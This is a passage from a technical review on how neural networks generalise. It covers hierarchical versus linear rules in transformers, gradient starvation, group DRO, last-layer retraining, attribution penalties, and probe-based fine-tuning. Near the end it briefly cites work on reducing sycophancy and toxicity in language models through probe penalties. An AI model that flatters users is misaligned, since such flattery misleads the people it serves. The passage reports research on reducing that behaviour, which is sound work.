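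However, Murty and colleagues had also used language modelling instead of sequence-to-sequence training. Ahuja and colleagues later trained models with each objective for the same number of steps on each task, and most of the alternatives to language modelling still failed, so longer training cannot be the whole explanation. The delay still matters in practice, because accuracy on held-out data that resembles the training data does not indicate that the rule is about to change.

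### Both rules in one network

During the delay, a network can already contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for them by pruning attention heads, the components that let one position in a sentence use information from others. They gave each head an adjustable gate, froze the network's weights, and trained the gates to turn off as many heads as possible while meeting a chosen goal. The table shows the results for a language model after 15,000 training steps.

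| Goal of the pruning | Accuracy on separating sentences |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Fit the ambiguous training data | 23% |
| Fit 100 of the separating sentences | 100% |
| Fit the training data but get separating sentences wrong | 0% |

The subnetwork in the last row still scored 100% on ordinary sentences, as the linear rule would. Pruning could find this subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network got only 5% of the separating sentences right. Both subnetworks remained through the rest of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule more closely.

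Like distributed alignment search, pruning is an optimised search, so it might create the effect it is meant to detect. The 48 gates allow about 280 trillion subnetworks. But the same pruning failed on networks with random weights, so the gates alone do not seem able to produce either rule.

In a more informative comparison, Ahuja and colleagues changed the training data, adding 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. The full network then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and they found no subnetwork for the linear rule after trying 128 different pruning settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no hierarchical subnetwork. Adding even a modest share of disambiguating examples may therefore prevent the unwanted rule from forming, whereas the choice of objective alone left it in place.

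Pruning may miss a rule that the network has learned, though. In networks with one attention head per layer, pruning found neither rule, although the full networks averaged about 70% on the separating sentences. Pruning whole heads may be too coarse to separate rules that share a head.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also reports that removing attention heads barely changed accuracy on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, accuracy rose or fell depending on the type of head removed.

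### When is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

The linear rule sounds simpler, so it is puzzling that language models often learn the other one. Ahuja and colleagues looked for an explanation in Bayesian statistics, which scores a hypothesis by

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

Here each hypothesis is a grammar that generates sentences. A grammar has a higher prior if it has fewer symbols and production rules, and a higher likelihood if it concentrates more of its probability on the sentences in the data.

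They compared four grammars on the simple agreement task. The hierarchical grammar builds sentences from nested phrases. The linear grammar builds them from left to right and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. The flat grammar lists the sentence patterns in the data, and the one-state grammar lets any category of word follow any other. The two datasets, one with 120 sentence patterns and the other with 12, contained only patterns that both the hierarchical and the linear grammar can produce. The table gives logarithms, so the prior and likelihood add up to the total, and the grammar with the total closest to zero scores best.

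| Score | Hierarchical | Linear | Flat | One-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, 120 patterns | −367 | −619 | −4567 | −58 |
| Likelihood, 120 patterns | −639 | −616 | −574 | −2297 |
| Total, 120 patterns | −1006 | −1235 | −5141 | −2355 |
| Prior, 12 patterns | −169 | −190 | −281 | −51 |
| Likelihood, 12 patterns | −34 | −30 | −30 | −121 |
| Total, 12 patterns | −203 | −220 | −311 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs 63 production rules instead of 38, so the hierarchical grammar scores better overall. With 12 patterns, the one-state grammar scores best because there is too little variety to justify a more complex grammar.

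Ahuja and colleagues then trained language models on 50,000 sentences from each dataset. The model trained on 120 patterns made the main verb agree with its subject in close to 100% of the separating sentences. The model trained on 12 did so about half the time, so it preferred neither rule. Qin and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of distinct syntax trees in the copied statements. Networks memorised the structures they had seen when there were fewer than five trees, reliably learned the hierarchical rule when there were 50 or more, and trained unstably in between.

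The Bayesian account fits these results, but the evidence for it is limited. The hierarchical grammar scores higher than the linear one on both datasets, so comparing only those two would predict that both models follow the hierarchical rule. The second model showed no preference, and the account can explain this only by including the one-state grammar. The account also scores whole sentences, as language modelling does, and Ahuja and colleagues did not work out an equivalent for the other objectives. They describe the match as a correlation and do not claim that the transformer contains such a grammar.

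### Newer tests of language modelling

Two recent studies found a weaker preference for the hierarchical rule. One of them, *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025), trained much smaller transformers, with about 200,000 parameters, as language models. The plain transformers preferred the hierarchical rule for German questions and passivisation but the linear rule for a version of tense reinflection. On English questions, they favoured the hierarchical rule's first word but gave more probability to the linear rule's complete question. Ahuja and colleagues scored only the first word on this task, so their 76% may overstate how often a network would produce the whole question correctly.

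DuSell and Cotterell also added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested clauses. The best version produced the complete hierarchical question 32% of the time, compared with typically 0% for earlier networks. The architecture therefore affects which rule a network learns, even when the objective and the data stay the same.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia text instead of synthetic sentences. They removed deeply nested sentences and those with another noun phrase between the subject and its verb, then trained a small GPT-2 model on the rest in two stages. In English, the model preferred the correct verb in 56.0% of their main set of test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. It did so in 61.5% when half the sentences in the first stage were of the kind they had removed. These models saw only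 50 million tokens per stage, so larger models might do better. Still, the result gives little reason to expect language modelling to find the hierarchical rule in natural text that contains almost no direct evidence for it.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions among those that fit the data. The grammar experiments suggest that which rule is simplest depends on what the loss measures. A linear rule may be the simplest way to pick the first word of a question, while a hierarchical rule may be the simplest way to predict whole sentences.

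*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a related mechanism, in which a network learns one feature quickly and so loses the gradient it needs to learn others. In the bird classifier, let m be the score multiplied by the correct label, so that a larger m means a more confident correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the push an example gives each weight is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. So once the background alone has raised m to 5, the bird's weight gets about one seventy-fifth of the push it got at the start.

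Something similar may happen in question formation. Once the linear rule gives the right output for every training question, those outputs provide almost no gradient towards a different rule. In language modelling, predicting the input words can still provide some.

*Gradient Starvation* says that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a simplified setting with two features of unequal strength. In one example, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could only just separate the classes, the network used mostly the horizontal position and ignored the vertical. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

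The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the score:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2) × score²

A very confident answer now adds more to the loss than it removes. With λ = 0.1, the loss on each example is lowest when m is about 1.6, so training pulls all the scores towards that size.

By evening out the scores, the penalty can change which features a classifier uses, but whether this helps the core feature depends on the data. For example, two waterbird photographs might have the same bird signal, c = 1, but different background signals, s = 3 and s = 0.5. The background alone would give one photograph six times the score of the other. Both can reach 1.6 only if the bird's weight is 1.6 and the background's weight is 0. If the background were the steady signal and the bird the variable one, the same penalty would push the bird's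 weight to 0. If both signals had the same strength in every photograph, the penalty would limit the score without favouring either feature.

*Gradient Starvation* tested the spectral decoupling penalty on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. On test images showing only the colour, both methods scored 9.4%. So the network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned to use colour, but it had also learned the digit shapes, which usually outweighed colour.

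The task with a dataset of celebrity faces was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The method does not need labels for the spurious feature during training, but this variant had four settings to tune. In the digit experiment, the researchers tuned every method on the test images, where the link between colour and label was reversed. A developer without such images would find it harder to choose the penalty's strength.

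## Does penalising errors on rare groups change the features or only their weights?

A developer who has labels for the spurious feature can penalise errors on the groups where that feature predicts the wrong label, which is a more direct approach than spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds this greatly improves accuracy on the rare groups. But in 2022 researchers got almost the same gain from ordinary networks by refitting only the final layer, which suggests that the penalty mostly changes how a network weights its features.

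### From the average loss to the worst-group loss

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give Waterbirds four groups. Standard training minimises the average loss, which we can write as a sum over groups:

average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, n is the total, and L_g is the average loss within the group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land, so that group's share is about 1.2%. A network could get all 56 wrong and still be right on 98.8% of the training set.

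Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of whichever group does worst:

worst-group loss = the largest L_g

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a network to minimise the average loss on the group where that loss is highest, regardless of the group's size. If waterbirds on land have the highest loss, the objective falls only when the network improves on them.

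Jumping from one worst group to the next can make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and change the weights gradually. In simplified form, training alternates two updates:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a gradient step on the network, multiplying each group's gradient by q_g.

Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, the rare group has a loss of 2, and the others each have a loss of 0.1. With η = 1, one update raises the rare group's weight to 0.69.

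In the two-feature bird classifier, the loss is exp(−(w_c + w_s)) when bird and background agree and exp(−(w_c − w_s)) when they disagree. For any given w_c, moving w_s away from 0 in either direction raises one of these losses, so the worst-group loss is lowest at w_s = 0. Minimising the average loss, with bird and background disagreeing in one photograph in ten, left w_s near 1.1. Changing the loss therefore changes the classifier's weight on the background but not its two features. A deep network can also learn a better representation of the bird.

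### Why the new loss needs regularisation

Changing the loss to penalise errors on rare groups may achieve little in a large network. If the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the original and changed objectives are both already near their minimum.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and the celebrity faces in CelebA. They also tested BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, first for the average loss and then for group DRO.

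| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, run to convergence | 60.0, 76.9 | 41.1, 41.1 | 65.7, 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3, 84.6 | 37.8, 86.7 | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7, 86.0 | 25.0, 88.3 | 66.0, 77.7 |

Both kinds of regularisation keep the network from fitting every training example, so it does worse on some of them, and the objective determines which. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7% when training minimised the average loss and 97.5% with group DRO.

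A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training.

### Refitting the last layer

We can't tell from these accuracies which part of the network improved. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary networks represent the bird much better than their worst-group accuracy suggests. They trained ResNet-50 on two versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 95% and 100% of the photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, these networks scored 93.7% and 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

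They therefore kept the features and replaced the weights on them. Their method, deep feature reweighting, is the best-known form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network in the usual way on the biased data.
2. Freeze all its layers except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take held-out examples in equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Run them through the frozen layers and record the resulting activations.
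5. Fit a logistic regression from these activations to the labels, and use it as the new last layer.

In practice, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The new layer can only take weighted sums of the frozen layers' activations. If it classifies the rare groups well, the core feature must already have been readable from those activations, so training the new layer tests what the frozen layers represent as well as repairing the model.

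### The 2022 comparison

In a second study, Izmailov and colleagues used the refit to test whether robust training produces better features. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and three other datasets. The first of these had satellite images labelled by land use, and the spurious feature was the region of the world. The second had chest X-rays labelled by whether they showed a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was a chest drain from earlier treatment. The third had online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature was the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

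On each dataset they trained networks with the average loss and with robust methods: reweighting by class, reweighting by group, and group DRO. They then refitted the last layer of each network on balanced data. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent.

| Training method | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6 | 90 |

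Refitting the last layer added 22.3 points to the standard network and nothing to the group DRO network. Across the datasets, no robust method beat standard training by more than 1 to 2 points once both had a refitted last layer. The comparison favoured group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues tuned its settings for worst-group accuracy but did not do so for standard training.

If group DRO had produced a better representation of the bird, its advantage should have survived refitting the last layer. The advantage disappeared, so it probably came from the original last layer. The best group DRO runs support this conclusion. Refitting improved them only on the satellite images, where the test photographs came from later years, so on the other datasets their last layers were already close to optimal.

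Many group DRO runs that went on too long had poor worst-group accuracy, and refitting the last layer raised it again. It seems that late in training the last layer can shift towards the spurious feature while the core feature can still be read from the network's representation. Experiments with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, gave a similar result on CelebA, where networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it.

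This may also explain why results for standard training vary so much. Sagawa and colleagues got between 6.7% and 63.7% on Waterbirds, depending on the regularisation. On a modified version of the dataset, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports 23.7% ± 21.1 points for standard training and 86.0% for group DRO. The weighting in the last layer looks much less stable than the features beneath it.

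### Pretraining and architecture matter more

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the network and its pretraining, testing 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after the refit. ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger image collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, about six points above the refitted ResNet-50. That difference was much larger than any made by a robust training method.

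Much of this performance comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2% with just a new last layer. ConvNeXt Large scored 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. The larger pretraining collection has many of the same bird species among its classes.

Waterbirds is a poor test of whether robust training improves features, because the pretrained model already has good ones. The satellite images and X-rays are better tests, since they look little like the photographs used in pretraining. But the X-ray training data had no group labels, so Izmailov and colleagues could test only reweighting by class on it. The satellite result is therefore probably the most informative one for group DRO on images.

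### What the refit can't detect

The 2022 results are good evidence about where the accuracy gain came from, but they do not show that group DRO leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Like any probe, the refit measures only what can be read from the activations, so two networks can do equally well on it and still differ in their earlier layers. Group DRO updates the whole network, so it may change other features or the way the network computes the core one. Even standard training changes more than the core feature, since on CelebA it made the spurious feature, gender, harder to read in many models.

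A feature's scale matters too, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Suppose the background signal in the activations is five times as large as the bird signal. The last layer then needs only a fifth of the weight to get the same score from the background, so a penalty on squared weights is one twenty-fifth as large. Training could help the last layer use the bird signal by making it larger, even if the bird was just as readable before. It is hard to say whether that would count as a better feature or a better weighting.

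Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance. They simulated 1,000 training examples with a core feature, a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time and was scaled up five times, and many noise features. Ordinary logistic regression classified most examples by the spurious feature and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

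They also derive the limiting weights for the harder case, where there are more noise features than examples. With the simulation's settings, their formula gives the core feature a weight of about 0.97 and the spurious one about 0.004. Whitening needs no group labels, but it can inflate uninformative directions when there is too little data to estimate the variances well.

Neither whitening nor refitting can help if the network never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves. The top half, the spurious feature, was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core feature, came in three versions, showing either a digit from a harder pair, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves matched in every training image, networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. Refitting still recovered high accuracy for the digits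 and the clothes, but the car or truck was only weakly readable. When 1% of the training images had mismatched halves, the core feature was readable with close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions.

Lubana and colleagues report better results than last-layer retraining on synthetic data when they fine-tune the whole network with their added penalties.

### How a simple spurious feature slows the core one

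The car or truck fails because the digit above it is much easier to learn. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this effect in *Complexity Matters*, using features whose difficulty they could set exactly. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one setting, the core feature is the product of ten particular entries and the spurious feature is the product of four others. A network takes longer to learn a product of more entries. The two features agree in a fraction λ of the training examples.

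The core feature took longer to learn when the spurious feature was simpler or λ was higher. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. With a constant supply of new examples, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly at a λ of 0.99. With limited data, slower learning meant worse final performance.

Qiu and colleagues derive the size of the slowdown. Once the network has made the best use of the spurious feature, it gives the correct label a probability of λ when the features agree and 1 − λ when they disagree. As in gradient starvation, the push on the core feature's weights is proportional to one minus that probability, so averaged over the examples it is

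λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

With no correlation, λ is 0.5 and the push is 0.5. The correlation therefore multiplies the push by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 when λ is 0.9 and about 0.04 when λ is 0.99. The slowdown starts earlier when the spurious feature is simpler.

Most individual hidden units specialised in either the core feature or the spurious one. At high λ, the spurious units kept their weights after the network had learned the core feature, but at a λ of about 0.6, those weights gradually shrank. Last-layer retraining worked by lowering the weights on the spurious units relative to those on the core units. On image datasets, too, few units had large weights for both features.

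This supports the 2022 explanation and shows that the repair changes little. The spurious units in the frozen layers still respond to the input, so further training on biased data could presumably raise their weights again.

### Finding balanced data

Last-layer retraining remains effective in practice, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls it the state of the art for group robustness. However, it depends on the held-out data. A 2023 study by LaBonte and colleagues suggested that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) concluded that this gain came mainly from hidden improvements in group balance.

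The researchers varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining the last layer on the held-out set clearly helped only when that set was more balanced than the training set. For a given ratio, retraining the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that ratio. This is further evidence that balancing the data mostly affects how the features are weighted. The match was closest on the toxic comments. On MultiNLI, equal groups were not the best choice.

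The balanced set may be hard to get. Some methods try to avoid needing group labels by briefly training a first network and treating the examples it gets wrong as the rare group. Qiu and colleagues found that this works when the network learns the spurious feature much earlier than the core one. When the network learned both at the same time, the method identified the rare group poorly, and upweighting the examples it picked out did not improve worst-group accuracy.

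The main evidence against retraining only the last layer comes from very small datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) applied group DRO to already biased networks, using scarce data with extreme correlations. Group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining, and Delzer and Bender attribute this to the fact that it updates all the parameters. That may be right, but the two methods also use the data differently. Last-layer retraining discards common examples until the groups are equal in size, which leaves very few examples when the rare group is tiny, while group DRO uses all the examples. Delzer and Bender also warn that choosing a method's settings becomes unreliable with so few rare examples in the validation set.

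### Language models

The comparisons by Izmailov, Hill and their colleagues include text, but only with BERT, a very small model by current standards. Studies of larger models have mostly measured outputs. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3 models of three sizes with several fine-tuning methods. On one instruction-following task with a spurious ratio of 90%, average accuracy was 32.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 37.1% after DPO. When the ratio was 10%, average accuracy after DPO was 40.1%. The objective affected accuracy, but we can't tell from these scores whether it changed the features or their weights.

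*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that take images and text. Prompting did not correct their reliance on spurious features, but fine-tuning on many different spurious correlations improved accuracy on correlations that were not in the training set, so the models had learned something more general than to ignore particular cues. Accuracy on ordinary images fell as the share of spurious examples in the fine-tuning data rose. Refitting on frozen activations from before and after this fine-tuning could help show whether the models had gained new features or were using old ones better.

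## Does penalising a feature stop the model from relying on it?

Unlike the methods that rebalance groups, a penalty on the spurious feature needs no rare examples. In the bird classifier, the developer can directly penalise the single weight for the background. A deep network has no such weight, so the developer has to penalise some measurement of how much the network relies on the background. Researchers have used the slope of the output with respect to the background pixels, the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the background from the activations, and the score of a probe.

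Training with a penalty usually lowers the penalised quantity, but the model may still rely on the feature. Checking whether it does requires a measurement that the penalty did not use.

### Penalising the slope

The best-known penalty of this kind, "right for the right reasons" (RRR), comes from a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. Someone marks the region of each training image that should not matter, and the loss becomes

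loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σᵢ (∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Here xᵢ runs over the pixels in the forbidden region, and pₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k. The derivative measures how fast the log probabilities change as pixel i changes.

For the bird classifier with cross-entropy loss, the penalty's background term is ((p₀ − p₁) × w_s)², where p₁ is the probability of a waterbird and p₀ that of a landbird. At a score of 1, p₁ is 0.73 and p₀ is 0.27. The penalty is then about 0.077λ for the classifier with weights of 0.4 on the bird and 0.6 on the background, and 0.034λ for the one with those weights swapped. Cross-entropy is the same for both, so the total loss is lower for the classifier that relies more on the bird.

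A small slope guarantees that changing the background has a small effect in a linear classifier, but not in a deep network. For example, the background might contribute tanh(5s) to the score, a curve that rises steeply near s = 0 and is almost flat at s = 1 and s = −1. The slope at s = 1 is about 0.0009, so the penalty is close to zero. Yet reversing the background from s = 1 to s = −1 changes its contribution from almost +1 to almost −1.

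### Penalising the contribution

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise a different measurement, contextual decomposition. It splits the numbers in each layer into β, the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the part that comes from everything else. It carries both parts forward to the output, where they add up to the ordinary class scores. The added loss is λ times the absolute difference between β, converted to a probability scale, and a target the developer sets. The target is zero for a region that should not matter.

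Contextual decomposition also uses less memory than training on a gradient, because it needs only the usual forward and backward pass. Training on a gradient requires computing the gradient of that gradient, which more than doubles the memory even for the simplest such method.

Rieger and colleagues' main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, about a tenth of them malignant. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. They located the patches automatically by colour and penalised any contribution from them. The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of malignant predictions that were correct.

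| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after discarding images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Slope penalty (RRR) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The new penalty did best, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than that from discarding the affected images. The slope penalty did much worse than no penalty, but the comparison may be unfair because Rieger and colleagues had to train it with small batches and a low learning rate due to memory limits.

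These scores are only indirect evidence about reliance on the patch. No malignant image in the data includes a patch, so the test doesn't measure how the network would classify a cancer with a patch next to it, which is the case that matters to a patient. Heatmaps made with another attribution method did give the patches less importance after training. Rieger and colleagues had frozen the early layers, so those layers still respond to patches as before. Any improvement came from how the later layers use that response, much as in last-layer retraining.

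### Colour is harder to forbid than a corner

Two tests on handwritten digits measure reliance more directly, because the spurious feature stops matching the label at test time. In one, a grey patch in a corner indicates the digit. In the other, each digit has its own colour in training, and the test images invert the colours. These are the test accuracies in per cent, averaged over thirty runs. Guessing gives 10%.

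| Training | Grey patch in a corner | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| Slope penalty (RRR) | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected gradients, a related penalty | 97.8 | 10.0 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.2 | 31.0 |

The patch occupies pixels that the digit does not need, and all three penalties work. Colour occupies the same pixels as the shape, so there is no region to forbid. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalised the contribution of single pixels, because one pixel can show a colour but not a shape. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, and accuracy increased with the strength of the penalty. The network had clearly started to use shape, but it still misclassified more than two thirds of the images.

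A measurement can also fall because the network ignores everything in the image, including colour. With expected gradients, the network reached 10.0% only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer for every image.

Results were more encouraging on text, where the misleading features were individual words, which, like a corner patch, are easy to single out. Rieger and colleagues inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, then tested on reviews where the words no longer indicated the answer. Accuracy was 56.6% after ordinary training and 75.4% with the penalty. When "he" and "she" were the misleading words, the penalty raised accuracy on test sentences containing them from 64.2% to 78.0%.

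Forbidding an input can also fail because other inputs carry the same information. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly recommended prison for 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%. Rieger and colleagues then reversed their loss to reward the network for giving race and its interactions more importance, and the rates fell to 39% and 20%. Accuracy stayed at about 68%. A developer who measured only the importance of race would have ranked this network worst of the three.

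### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Medical images are a harder test because the spurious signal may be spread across the whole picture. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from two directions. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients' X-rays were taken from one direction, and this link was reversed in the validation and test sets. Radiologists drew boxes around the regions that showed the disease.

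They compared five ways to use the boxes:

- They trained on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the boxes.
- They added an activation-difference penalty, equal to the distance between the network's activations for the full image and for the shuffled version.
- They trained an adversary to tell those two sets of activations apart, and trained the network to defeat it.
- They penalised the slope, outside the boxes, of the difference between the two class scores (GradMask).
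- They used the RRR penalty.

They then measured how well each network predicted the disease and how much its saliency map, a heatmap of the slopes, overlapped with the boxes.

| Training | AUC with the view reversed | Overlap with the boxes | AUC when view and disease are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Activation difference | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
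| Adversary | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, meaning it ranked a sick patient above a healthy one only a fifth of the time, because it mostly relied on the view. GradMask improved the saliency map most but predicted no better than chance. The activation-difference penalty gave the best predictions, though it barely changed the map.

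The gains were smaller in a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals. When the link between hospital and diagnosis was reversed, ordinary training scored 0.70 and the best method, shuffling, scored 0.77. GradMask and the activation-difference penalty slightly improved both the map and the predictions, while shuffling improved only the predictions. Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between the quality of the map and the quality of the predictions across all the runs on real X-rays. The two were related only on a synthetic task, where the spurious feature was a small box in a fixed corner.

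They conclude that saliency maps are doubtful evidence of what a network has learned, and that poor generalisation may not come from any particular region. Their results are stronger evidence against the maps than against penalties in general. The rise from 0.20 to 0.68 reflects a large drop in reliance on the view. The penalty that achieved it also comes closest to the definition of reliance, since it compares the network's response before and after a change to the background.

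The same penalty lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when view and disease were unrelated, perhaps because the pixels outside the boxes also help with the diagnosis. Viviano and colleagues chose every method's settings on validation images in which the link between view and disease was reversed. A developer who has such images could also use them to refit the last layer.

### Training against a classifier that reads the attribute

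Adversarial removal requires the value of the spurious feature for each example, but not its location in the image. An encoder turns the input into activations, a task head predicts the label from them, and an adversary is trained to predict the spurious feature from the same activations.

1. The adversary updates its weights to predict the attribute better.
2. The task head updates its weights to predict the label better.
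3. The encoder receives the gradient from the task head as usual, but receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed.

The encoder's update is therefore

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the task loss − λ × gradient of the adversary's loss)

so it moves towards activations that help the task head and hurt the adversary.

In the bird classifier, suppose the encoder passes on w_s × s with w_s = 0.6, and the adversary multiplies this by a = 1 and predicts the background from the sign. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to w_s is about −0.35, so an ordinary gradient step would raise w_s and make the background easier to predict, while the reversed step lowers w_s.

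If the steps are too large, w_s may jump past zero to −0.6. The adversary, with a still at 1, then predicts the wrong background every time. No information about the background has been lost, since a new adversary with a = −1 would predict it perfectly. The first adversary's failure shows only that it can't predict the background with its current weights.

Elazar and Goldberg found this problem in text classifiers in 2018. During training, their adversary's accuracy fell to about chance, which suggested that the encoder had removed the attribute. But a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's activations could still recover it. The usual caution about flexible probes, which control tasks address, applies to this new classifier too. Even so, the original adversary's failure doesn't prove that the encoder removed the attribute.

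Adversarial removal is also meant to achieve more than a developer may need, since the task head may not use a feature that is still readable. Full removal can even be undesirable. If bird and background match in 95% of the training photographs, any encoder that lets the task head identify the bird also lets the adversary predict the background with 95% accuracy by assuming that the two match. Reducing the adversary to chance would therefore remove information about the bird as well. Training the adversary on balanced data could avoid this, but would again require the rare examples in which bird and background don't match.

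Viviano and colleagues used a variant of this method in which the adversary had three hidden layers and learned faster than the encoder. The variant raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.62 on pneumonia but scored slightly below ordinary training on enlarged hearts. It was also much harder to train than the activation-difference penalty.

### Probe penalties in a language model

In language models, the unwanted feature is often a property of the response, such as flattery or toxicity, so no region of the input contains it. A probe on the model's activations can measure the feature instead. Papadatos and Freedman reported in 2024 that penalising a probe's score reduced sycophancy.

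Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, looked at both the model's behaviour and the probes after fine-tuning. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training, reply to toxic online comments. An existing text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not, and they trained linear probes to predict the label from layer 20 activations averaged over the reply.

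The probes entered training in two different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments under the loss

loss = language-modelling loss + λ × the probe's toxicity probability

with the probe frozen. The gradient passes through the probe into the model, so it changes the activations directly. This might suit a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

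For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe marked the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and standard DPO then trained the model on these pairs. No gradient passes through the probe because it only chooses the training pairs. For comparison, another run used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

After training, Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 held-out comments. They also tested two kinds of probe that training had not used. They fitted the held-out probes to the original model on separate data and the retrained probes to the finished model.

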